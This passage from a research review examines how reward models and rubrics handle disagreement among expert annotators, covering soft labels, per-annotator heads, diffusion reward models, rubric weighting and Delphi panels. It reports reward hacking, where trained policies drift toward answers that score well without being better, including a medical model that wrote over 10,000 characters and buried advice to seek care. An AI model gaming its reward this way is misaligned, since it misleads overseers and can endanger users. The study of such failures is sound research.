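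Fang and colleagues train their model by adding the loss on the anchor labels to the soft-label loss on comparisons. They tested it on RewardBench, a common test of whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. When trained on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, the model with anchors was 82.1% accurate, compared with 73.2% for the same design without anchors, 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels and 75.9% for one with majority labels. When trained on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, the model with anchors reached 82.7%, compared with 78.7% without anchors, 79.4% for Bradley-Terry with soft labels and 77.7% with majority labels. Gains were smaller on a second benchmark, where one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref did slightly worse than soft-label Bradley-Terry (58.2% against 59.3%).

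The anchors also helped in reinforcement learning. The unanchored mean-and-variance model and the majority-label model soon led the policy towards answers that scored well without being better, while the anchored models remained stable. Another reward model measured true quality in this test.

These results provide little evidence about whether the predicted spread matches people's disagreement. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, not from the annotators, so the scale reflects how those systems grade. The anchors also gave the reward model a second source of training labels, which none of the single-score models in the main comparison had, and this alone could explain much of the gain in accuracy. The method would also work with anchors from experts, who would only have to mark each answer as poor, acceptable or good. If several experts marked the same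 answer, the share choosing each grade would directly measure the spread of their judgments.

### Separate models for separate views

Even a correct spread does not show who holds which view. If R and T both have wide spreads, the same physicians may dislike both answers, or each answer may have its own supporters. A developer can keep this information by giving each annotator a separate output, or head, on top of a shared network. The input is the case, and each label updates only the head of the person who gave it. The developer needs to know who gave each label and to have enough labels from each annotator.

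An ensemble of reward models can store a spread of judgments without recording who made each one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several complete reward models and weights them so that, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who preferred it. It adds the models one at a time, training each on the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones missed, and reports an approximate match on real datasets.

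A mix of two models reproduces the panel's vote shares exactly, which a single set of scores could not do. One model has a weight of 0.6 and ranks R over T over W (waiting a week), and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks T over W over R. No other mix of rankings would match the panel's shares. But vote shares do not always determine which camps exist. If experts split evenly on all three pairs, half might rank R over T over W and half the reverse, or half might rank T over R over W and half the reverse.

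A mixture of heads does not necessarily preserve disagreement. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to learn from crowd workers' comparisons of simulated robot movements. Four heads score each movement, a gating network sets each head's weight, and the weighted sum of the scores goes into the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term encourages use of all four heads. PrefMoE had the best average result in each of three groups of tasks, though not on every task.

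The gate's input includes the movement but not who judged it, and the final output is again one number. If one head gave R a score of 10 and another gave it 0, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the policy would receive a 6. This design suits annotators who apply different criteria to different cases, but it cannot represent two opinions about the same case.

### Diffusion reward models

A bell curve has only one peak, so it represents ratings of 1, 5, 1 and 5 as centred on 3, a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the method behind diffusion policies. A language model whose parameters stay fixed turns the question and answer into a list of numbers. During training, a small network receives those numbers and a recorded rating with random noise added, and learns to predict the noise by minimising squared error. To score an answer, the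 network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one possible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 ratings, which can form several clusters.

The same network can learn from pairwise labels, but these contain no ratings to add noise to. Wang and colleagues therefore invent a target score for each answer, with the winner always one point above the loser, and add a Bradley-Terry loss. Because the margin is fixed, the targets don't distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one, so the version trained on ratings is better suited to storing disagreement.

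### Does the predicted spread match people?

HelpSteer2 and MultiPref allow a direct test because both now include individual judgments. Three to five annotators rated each HelpSteer2 answer from 1 to 5, and four annotators compared each MultiPref pair. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. They left out pairs where annotators disagreed only slightly. *Position* cited this analysis for its rates of disagreement.

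Ordinary reward models scored two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings separated the answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on such scores would learn nearly as strong a preference from the disputed pairs as from the agreed ones.

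Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could recognise pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
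| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Categorical | not tested | 0.648 |

Keeping every vote did not help the Bradley-Terry model detect disputed pairs at all, possibly in part because it also gives small reward gaps to pairs everyone considers equal. Predicting a spread did help, and with the new loss it did not reduce accuracy in choosing the preferred answer. That accuracy was 66% on MultiPref with the new loss and 53% with the original. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair, even the best detector would pick the undisputed pair as the more disputed about one time in three.

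Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model's ratings with the annotators' on HelpSteer2, where 24% of answers had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of ratings has to move to match another. For helpfulness, the diffusion model's ratings were closer to the annotators', with a distance of 0.80 compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gave every answer the overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

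The model produced separate clusters for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. So the clusters carry some information about disagreement but often appear where there is little. The comparison did not include a mean-and-variance model, so it does not show that several peaks work better than one wide peak.

Most of this disagreement was about things on which professionals would seldom disagree. In samples that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, answer length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. A large difference in length may be easier for a model to detect than a disagreement between two schools of medicine about treatment.

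### Little gain on disputed posts

Two studies of offensive language are less encouraging. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained the same language model on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate head for each of 106 workers.

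| | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hateful versus offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate heads | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot fix these labels and that developers have to change how they collect them. They have some evidence that the disputes were not just carelessness, since workers who chose different labels had highlighted the same words as evidence about as often as workers who agreed.

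But accuracy is a poor test here, because the majority of three workers is partly a matter of chance. If all possible workers would split 60/40 between two labels, and three of them disagree, the more popular label wins only 60% of the time. A perfect model of the population would therefore be only 60% accurate on such posts, close to what these models achieved. Singh and colleagues also found little change in accuracy on two of their datasets, where the benefit was a better match with the shares. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the separate heads: the model averaged them all when in use, so a minority view that one head had learned could disappear again.

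Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, measured the match with annotators directly. Nine annotators, three native speakers for each of three dialects, judged whether 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments were sexist. They disagreed on 34% of the comments. When they saw 96 comments again, they gave the same label 93% of the time on average, so occasion noise was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

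Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' shares on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. They had mostly made predictions less confident on all comments. If a model lowers its prediction from 95% to 70% for a comment that two of three annotators called sexist, its error falls from 28 percentage points to 3. The same change on a comment that all three called sexist raises the error from 5 points to 30. Averaged over all comments, soft labels still gave a slightly better match than majority labels. Separate heads did slightly better than soft labels overall, but did not consistently help on contested comments.

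Neither method reliably found the contested comments. The best AUROC was 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple word-frequency model. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that the models came closer to the annotators on average without learning what people disagree about.

The HateXplain workers and the Arabic annotators recruited through the online platform Prolific were not judging professional questions, so the effects may be larger or smaller among physicians or lawyers. Experts might follow more consistent principles, which would make their disagreements easier to predict. But their time is expensive, and a developer who can afford only three opinions per case will have the same trouble estimating what share of experts hold each view.

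### Psychiatrists' ratings in MENTAT

The best example with real experts is MENTAT, a set of 203 psychiatric questions from *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 57 are deliberately ambiguous and concern triage, such as whether to admit someone involuntarily, and documentation, such as how to bill for a visit. Eight clinicians rated each question's five answer options from 0 to 100 and could rate more than one highly.

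If eight clinicians had each rated all 57 questions once, there would be 456 sets of ratings. There were 657, so in at least 201 of them the clinician must have been rating a question they had already rated. These repeats could help measure occasion noise, although the patient's gender may have changed between showings.

Lamparth and colleagues first turn the ratings into pairwise labels. If a clinician gives option i a higher rating than option j, i wins, whether the ratings were 90 and 10 or 51 and 50. They then fit a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model, which has parameters for each annotator as well as for each option:

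P(i beats j, according to annotator a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[γ_a + α_a(β_i − β_j)]))

The β values measure how strongly the group favours each option. The slope α_a describes how sharply annotator a separates the options, and γ_a is that annotator's offset. If β_i is 1 higher than β_j and the offset is zero, an annotator with a slope of 2 prefers i 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 prefers it 62%.

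The final labels leave out α and γ. They give each option a probability proportional to exp(β), so a question with only these two options would have 73% for i and 27% for j. This keeps some of the group's uncertainty but not the individual views. The model corrects for how decisive each annotator is, but all annotators share the same β values and the slopes are always positive, so it cannot properly represent two clinicians who rank the options in opposite orders. Their disagreement pulls the β values together, as indecision would, and ends up in the labels as general uncertainty.

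One of the experts then identified options that were objectively wrong, such as an incorrect billing code. Lamparth and colleagues set the probability of those options to zero and rescaled the rest. This is a sensible way to keep mistakes out of a soft label. Most of the deleted options already had a probability of 20% or less, but a few had more, and in those cases a single expert removed an option that had considerable support from colleagues.

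MENTAT is a test set and is too small to train a large reward model, though its probabilities could serve as soft labels. None of the studies discussed here trained a mean-and-variance, ensemble or diffusion reward model on repeated judgments by professionals and checked its predictions against the spread of those judgments.

### Using the spread to train a policy

Storing a spread makes no difference if the policy's reward is only the mean. One alternative is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, so that disputed answers score lower. Another is to use a low quantile, such as the score that only 1% of judgments fall below. For a bell curve, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so the two methods are equivalent.

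The choice can matter a great deal. In the earlier example where the six physicians who favour R fear a delay, those six rate R 10, T 1 and W 0, and the other four rate R 0, T 10 and W 5.

| Reward | R | T | W | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | R |
| 1% quantile of a bell curve with the same mean and spread | −5.4 | −5.7 | −3.7 | W |
| 1% quantile of the actual ratings | 0 | 1 | 0 | T |

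The mean ranks the majority's choice first. The bell curve ranks waiting first, although no physician does, because the ratings for waiting vary least. The quantile of the actual ratings ranks T first because T's worst rating is 1 instead of 0.

A low quantile gives a small group of experts something close to a veto. That protects a minority who have noticed a danger, but it gives the same power to one physician who has misread the notes. It also lets the majority block the minority's preferred answer. Penalising the standard deviation can be worse, because unusually high ratings can lower an answer's score just as unusually low ones do. If six physicians rate an answer 5 and four rate it 10, its mean minus one standard deviation is 4.6. An answer that all ten rate 5 would score higher, although no physician prefers it.

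Siththaranjan and colleagues found a case where caution helped. They trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without marking which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. With the 1% quantile, the categorical model did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement in this data came from two sets of instructions, one of them about safety, so a pessimistic rule was bound to favour the safe answer, but there is no such obvious choice when experts disagree over two defensible treatments.

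For ordinary ranking, the benefit of storing a spread seems small. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's score when choosing the best of several, and accuracy rose by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. Letting the reward model abstain on the 30% of cases where it was least certain helped more, raising accuracy on the rest by about 5 to 7 points on one benchmark and by an average of 2.8 on another.

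With separate models for each camp, the developer can train a policy on one camp's reward. That policy preserves the chosen camp's view, even if it is a minority, but loses the other view. MaxMin-RLHF, which Xu and colleagues mention, instead maximises the benefit to the worst-served camp. With the ratings above, its policy would recommend R about 47% of the time and T about 53%, which gives both camps an average of 5.3. These percentages would be the same if one camp had nine members and the other had one, so the method protects a minority whether its members are dissenting specialists or simply mistaken.

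A policy could also respond to a wide spread by asking the user for more information. Asking avoids choosing a side and suits cases where experts disagree because facts are missing, as in some of the HealthBench disputes. It cannot settle a disagreement between physicians who already have all the facts, and the spread alone does not show whether missing facts caused the disagreement.

Current evaluations may also discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to replies that asked for clarification and 8.5 to replies that covered several interpretations. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, they found six underspecified cases in which one model asked the user to clarify. The model that asked lost in five of the six.

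## Rubric weights as one author's priorities

Reward models infer what experts value from their choices or ratings. A rubric asks an expert to state it in advance, as criteria with numbers attached. Developers then usually score an answer by the weighted share of criteria it meets:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

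### How two numbers reverse a ranking

Suppose a rubric for the hypothetical panel's patient has three criteria: the answer urges same-day referral, explains testing first, and asks for missing history. Answer X meets the first and third, and answer Y meets the second and third. A physician who fears a late diagnosis might weight these criteria 8, 3 and 4, so X scores 12/15 and Y scores 7/15. A colleague who worries about needless referrals might swap the 8 and the 3.

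| Weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 4 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 3, 8, 4 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two (5.5, 5.5, 4) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The two physicians agree on which criteria each answer meets and disagree only about two of the weights. X's lead is the referral weight minus the testing weight, divided by the total weight, so the history weight can shrink the lead but never reverse it. Averaging the two physicians' weights produces a tie, which hides their disagreement.

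If the panel's six supporters of referral used the first set of weights and the other four used the second, the averages would be 6, 5 and 4. X would score 0.67 and Y 0.60. Even this small lead can have the same effect in training as a larger one. In GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that *Rubrics as Rewards* uses, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers resemble X and half resemble Y, each answer like X is one standard deviation above the average whether the scores are 0.67 and 0.60 or 0.80 and 0.47. Training would therefore push the policy towards referral just as hard as if the developer had used only the first physician's weights.

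An answer that met all three criteria would score 1 under any of these weights, so adding up points also rewards covering both views, even if the resulting advice is incoherent.

### Where the weights come from

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more careful procedures for setting weights. In this public test, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 legal and financial questions and their rubrics. For each criterion, the expert first chooses one of six levels, from "critically detrimental" to "critically important", and then a whole number in that level's range. Critically important criteria get 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7 and slightly important ones 1 to 3. Undesirable features, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, get −1 to −10, and no criterion can be weighted 0. The score is the total points divided by the sum of the positive weights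 only, so a bad enough answer can score below zero.

Choosing a level first should make the weights less erratic, but the same reversal can still happen. Two physicians could both call referral and testing "important", and one could give them 7 and 4 points while the other gave them 4 and 7. If history is worth 4 points, X would win by 0.73 to 0.53 under the first set of weights and lose by the same margin under the second.

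Sometimes no expert chooses the weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an AI model labelled the criteria and the researchers converted the labels to numbers by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Two important criteria therefore outweigh an essential one. For *ClinConsensus*, a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave all 30 criteria for each case the same weight. They concede that this does not reflect how serious different clinical errors are. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment about priorities, since it would make X and Y tie.

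Evidence on how much weights matter in practice is mixed. Models trained in *Rubrics as Rewards* without importance labels scored 38.8% on a set of HealthBench questions, compared with 37.2% for models trained with them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had an AI model compare criteria in pairs and derived weights from the results. These weights predicted which answer people preferred up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did, though the paper warns that models may lack the knowledge to weight criteria in fields such as healthcare.

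Both results are averages over many questions, which can hide reversals. Positive weights can reverse the order of two answers only when each meets a desirable criterion that the other misses, as with X and Y. A benchmark with few such pairs would show little effect from the weights, even if they decided every contested case.

### Accepting, grading and writing a rubric

High agreement on rubrics can mean that experts accept the criteria, that they grade answers alike when using them, or that they would have written and weighted the same rubric themselves. Akyürek and colleagues measured the first two. Experts who had not written the task reviewed each criterion and agreed 93.9% of the time that it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. But a lawyer could accept all twenty criteria in a rubric and still think the rubric omits the most important point, or that a criterion weighted 10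 should be weighted 3.

Two experts graded two AI models' answers to 101 of the tasks by marking whether each criterion was present. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was a kappa of 0.589, although the instructions had asked for criteria objective enough that most readers would agree on them. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, three experts who graded work against fixed rubrics agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. That figure is not corrected for chance, so it is not directly comparable with the kappa.

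Graders can agree almost perfectly and still disagree deeply about the task. The two physicians in the example would agree on every grade for X and Y, with a kappa of 1, and still rank X and Y in opposite orders. Making criteria easier to check may even shift more of the disagreement from grading to the choice of criteria and weights, which agreement between graders doesn't measure.

Fewer studies ask experts to write rubrics independently. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) analysed ten assignments in which three annotators each wrote a rubric for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two annotators' rubrics differed by 3.6 criteria on average. When annotators scored the same answers, only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Yet the annotators rated every automatically generated rubric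 as acceptable or mainly acceptable. Some of the gap in scores came from how finely the annotators divided the criteria and when they gave partial credit, rather than from different priorities.

Zheng and colleagues also had physicians answer 285 of the study's cases, and an independent group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may have had no objection to the other criteria and simply written shorter replies, and more than half of those who wrote or graded answers were residents. Still, the result is another sign that physicians can accept many criteria they would not think to address themselves.

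### Two clinicians for each case

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether experts would write the same rubric. Its subject is Hyperscribe, software that listens to medical consultations and drafts updates to the patient's record. Twenty clinicians took part, and two of them independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 cases.

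Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five draft notes, and marked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, and an AI grader scored those two notes three times. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the study used 1,646 of them.

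Seven versions of Hyperscribe then produced ten notes per case, and the AI grader scored these with both clinicians' rubrics. For the first four versions, the median Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.57. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that three pairs of notes are in the same order in both rankings for every pair that is reversed. For the last three versions, the median fell to between 0.38 and 0.43.

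The acceptance test could not have prevented this, because it checked only one of the 45 possible pairs of ten notes for each author. Two clinicians could agree on the best and worst notes for quite different reasons, which would lead them to rank other notes differently.

Shah and colleagues attribute the later fall in agreement to a ceiling effect. As Hyperscribe improved, the median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%. Notes with nearly equal scores are harder to rank, so agreement falls even if nobody's standards have changed. The explanation is convincing because the same rubrics scored every version and only the notes had changed. But it does not account for the disagreement about the earlier notes, whose scores varied widely. The AI grader was not the main cause either, since its repeated scores for a note typically matched exactly.

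Clinicians working fully independently might have disagreed even more, because every rubric had to include one criterion for completeness and another for not repeating information already in the record, and clinicians could start from a ready-made draft. Some of the disagreement may be occasion noise, since a clinician who wrote the rubric again a month later would probably have changed it too. The rubrics covered only how faithfully a note recorded the consultation, and rubrics about which treatment to choose could differ more.

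The acceptance test may also have exaggerated some preferences, because a rubric written to pass it can turn a near tie into a large gap. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), quotes a clinician who sometimes felt the task was to find "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system.

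OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric per case. The median tau between its rubrics and the clinicians' was 0.34 to 0.44 for the early versions and 0.42 to 0.46 for the later ones. For the later versions, this matched or exceeded the clinicians' agreement with each other. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better AI-written rubrics, but they report generating only one such rubric per case, so the change more likely came from the notes. The result also doesn't mean that the model captured both clinicians' views, because a rubric that lies between two opinions can agree with each of them better than they agree with each other.

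Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the clinicians' work, and four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors. The company benefits if two-cent rubrics can replace some that cost about $29.50, and low agreement between clinicians makes the AI-written rubrics look better by comparison. The study still deserves attention because few others have two experts write rubrics for the same cases.

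### Adding points or requiring criteria together

Even with the same criteria and weights, the rule for combining them can change which answer scores highest. When points are summed, an answer can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. If urging referral is worth 8 points, explaining testing 3 and asking about history 4, an answer that doesn't urge referral can make up 7 of the 8 lost points by doing the other two.

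*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a model can exploit this. The researchers trained a small language model on medical questions with an additive rubric reward. Its score on rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text.

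One alternative divides the criteria into groups and gives points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

S = Σ Wₖ Πqᵢ / Σ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of group k. The product Πqᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies every criterion in that group and 0 otherwise. Grouping the medical criteria this way, without changing their wording, raised appropriateness to 34.9. Having the AI grader read the whole rubric and give a single score raised it to 36.7. New weights did not help (25.3), and making the answers 42% shorter barely helped (27.1).

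The full method also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition under which the whole group fails, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, and a version with partial credit for each group did about as well, at 36.3. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from all-or-nothing scoring. All of these models still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model, although the untrained model's cautious answers met fewer of the rubric's criteria. An AI model judged appropriateness. The results also varied by field. Grouping the original criteria helped little in science, while additive training improved creative writing.

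It makes sense to require that certain criteria be met together when experts agree on a danger. No amount of advice about fluids should make up for failing to send a patient with a heart attack to hospital. Where experts disagree, though, someone has to decide which criteria to group this way. The next table uses the averaged weights, under which X and Y tied.

| Criteria that must hold together | X | Y |
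|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Referral and history | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Testing and history | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Grouping referral with history breaks the tie in favour of the six physicians, and grouping testing with history breaks it in favour of the four. If all three criteria must hold, only an answer that covers both views gets any credit.

Adding up the weighted scores settles a different dispute, about how much of one quality makes up for the lack of another. With the first physician's weights, asking for missing history is worth half as much as urging referral. Another physician might think that no number of questions could replace a referral, but a sum can express that only by giving referral a very large weight. In both cases, whoever wrote the scoring code may have made the decision without any expert considering it.

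Zheng and colleagues use a rule between the two. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria gets no credit. An answer that meets 10 gets 1/21, and each further criterion adds 1/21, up to 1 for all 30. They set the threshold at the average number of criteria that the physicians' own answers met, rounded to a whole number. But the median physician's answer met only nine, so at least half of those answers would have received no credit. Credit also depends only on how many criteria an answer meets, so one answer could earn credit largely for communication and general safety while another with nine detailed clinical points got none.

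### When a model writes the rubric again

Many developers have an AI model write the rubrics. This may not remove the dependence on one author's priorities, because the same model can produce different rubrics for the same task. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model write three rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks. A second model then used them to score proposed code changes.

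Scores for the same code change differed by about 0.11 between rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the second model graded the same changes repeatedly with a fixed rubric, the rankings had an average tau of 0.96. With a newly written rubric, tau fell to between 0.73 and 0.75, and the standard deviation of scores was about four times as large. These taus can't be compared directly with the clinicians', because Gerek and colleagues deliberately chose code changes of very different quality, which are easier to rank consistently.

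The overall chance of scoring a working change above a failing one stayed between 82% and 84% across the three sets of rubrics. Many individual rankings still depended on which rubric the model wrote, which a developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tests generated rubrics as training rewards, separate rubrics from one model led to mixed verdicts in 27 of 45 test environments.

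Rubrics for the same task can differ in both their criteria and their weights. *RubricRM* (2026) generated five rubrics for each instruction to create or edit an image. The criteria had an average similarity of 0.76 for creating images and 0.80 for editing them, while the weights of matching criteria differed by about 0.1. For these tasks, rubrics seem to vary at least as much in their criteria as in their weights.

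When a model writes the rubric, switching models amounts to changing the author. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which rubrics were consistent within one model but differed considerably between models. *RubricBench* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written rubrics by asking two people to choose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with AI-written ones, so their verdicts differed greatly depending on who had written the rubric.

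Two rubrics can produce similar scores even when their criteria differ. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, using 105 HealthBench questions with both expert and AI-written rubrics, whose scores were moderately correlated. When they had a model edit its answers to meet every criterion in the AI-written rubric, the answers gained at most 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed. When they instead edited answers to fail the AI-written rubric, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met.

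The two kinds of rubric therefore agreed much more about what made an answer bad than about how to improve a fairly good one. A policy trained on the AI-written criteria could satisfy all of them and still be little better by the experts' standards. The test counted criteria without weighting them, so the two kinds of rubric could differ even more once weights are included.

### Whether others can challenge the weights

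A rubric can make one physician's priorities look like an objective measurement. Supporters reply that the priorities are at least written down, and *Rubrics as Rewards* presents rubrics as a transparent alternative to reward models trained on preferences. If a rubric gives 8 points for referral and 3 for testing, a physician who prefers testing can object to those numbers. A pairwise label doesn't record the labeler's reasons, so a colleague can't contest them.

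Because the weights are written down, a developer can also recalculate the scores with another expert's weights. This requires no new grading if a grader has already recorded which criteria each answer meets. For X and Y, the recalculation would show that the winner depends on whose weights the developer uses. To learn this from pairwise labels, the developer would have to ask more experts to compare the answers.

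This advantage depends on the scoring method. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, giving an AI grader the whole rubric and asking for one score produced the best results overall. That method also raised appropriateness to 36.7 in the medical experiment. But the grader then determines how much each criterion counts, and this weighting is as hidden as a reward model's. The paper acknowledges that fixed weights are easier to interpret but harder to tune.

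A rubric also shows only the reasons its author managed to write down, so a colleague who can dispute a weight of 8 may not notice that a criterion is missing. The clinicians in the Hyperscribe study found treatment plans and patients' emotions especially hard to turn into criteria. Shah and colleagues quote one who said that "rubrics tended to be very generic", mostly for treatment plans. The hypothetical panel's choice between referral and testing is this kind of decision.

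Developers can also try to recover the priorities behind pairwise labels. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) uses an AI model to derive written criteria from people's choices between answers. Five runs on different samples of the same dataset produced five different sets of criteria, yet their accuracy on each benchmark varied by less than half a percentage point. Because different criteria can predict people's choices about equally well, accurate predictions alone cannot show which reasons people actually had.

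## Combining a panel: Delphi, weighted pooling and rubrics written by committee

A rubric written by one expert applies that expert's priorities to every score, so some developers ask a panel to write it. Governments and companies have long consulted expert panels about risks and forecasts, and four of their procedures are still widely used: Delphi, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. In all four, each expert gives a judgment alone before anyone combines the answers. The procedures differ in whether the experts then argue with one another and in how much of their disagreement remains in the final result.

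### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the early 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that its aim was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire without meeting, an organiser sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, and they all answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Between rounds, the organiser reports the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend or revise their answer. The group's result is a statistic such as the median of the last round's answers.

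In that version, only the minority of experts whose answers are away from the middle have to give reasons. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, some later organisers share every comment, while others share only the comments of panellists whose ratings were unusually high or low.

Delphi doesn't require unanimity, and answers may still vary widely in the last round. But organisers in medicine often set a threshold, such as agreement by 75% of the panel, and report whether each item reached consensus. That result can depend on the rating scale. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites a comparison of three scales in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale with a 75% threshold produced the least.

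### Better judgment or conformity

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested whether the later rounds make a group more accurate. His subjects were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and he asked them questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers and then answered again. The group's median became more accurate on 89 of the 220 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

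A second chance to think does not explain the gain. When two groups each answered 20 questions a second time without feedback, 13 medians improved and 16 got worse.

Yet people mostly moved their answers towards the group's, and how far they moved them depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth. The spread of answers also shrank by more than the error did, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". A narrow spread in the last round therefore makes a group look more accurate than it is.

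Conformity can still improve the result if the people who refuse to move know more than the rest. Suppose the true answer is 100. Half the group says 110 and keeps that answer, and the other half says 200, so the average is 155. If the second half moves to 155, the new average is about 133, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything. Dalkey found that the students who kept their answers had been more accurate in the first round, and this accounted for part of the improvement. But if the true answer had been 200, the same change would have moved the average further from it. When professionals disagree about a treatment, nobody can check whether those who keep their answers are well informed or just stubborn.

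Researchers disagree about whether sharing reasons helps. In Dalkey's experiments, it did not make the answers more accurate. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panellists' detailed reasoning is the best cue to the truth. They can both be right, because Dalkey's students could offer one another only more guesses, and he points out that none of his experiments supplied hard information. A physician, by contrast, can give colleagues evidence by mentioning a laboratory result they overlooked.

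The reasons real panellists give for changing their scores fit both explanations. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* analysed 2,298 such reasons from participants in Delphi surveys. The most common were having had time to reflect (23%) and "vicarious thinking" (21%), which means considering the matter from someone else's point of view. Participants attributed 68% of the vicarious thinking to seeing other people's scores. A score shows that a colleague disagrees but not why, so participants may have thought again or simply deferred. They may also be reluctant to admit that they changed a score to match the group.

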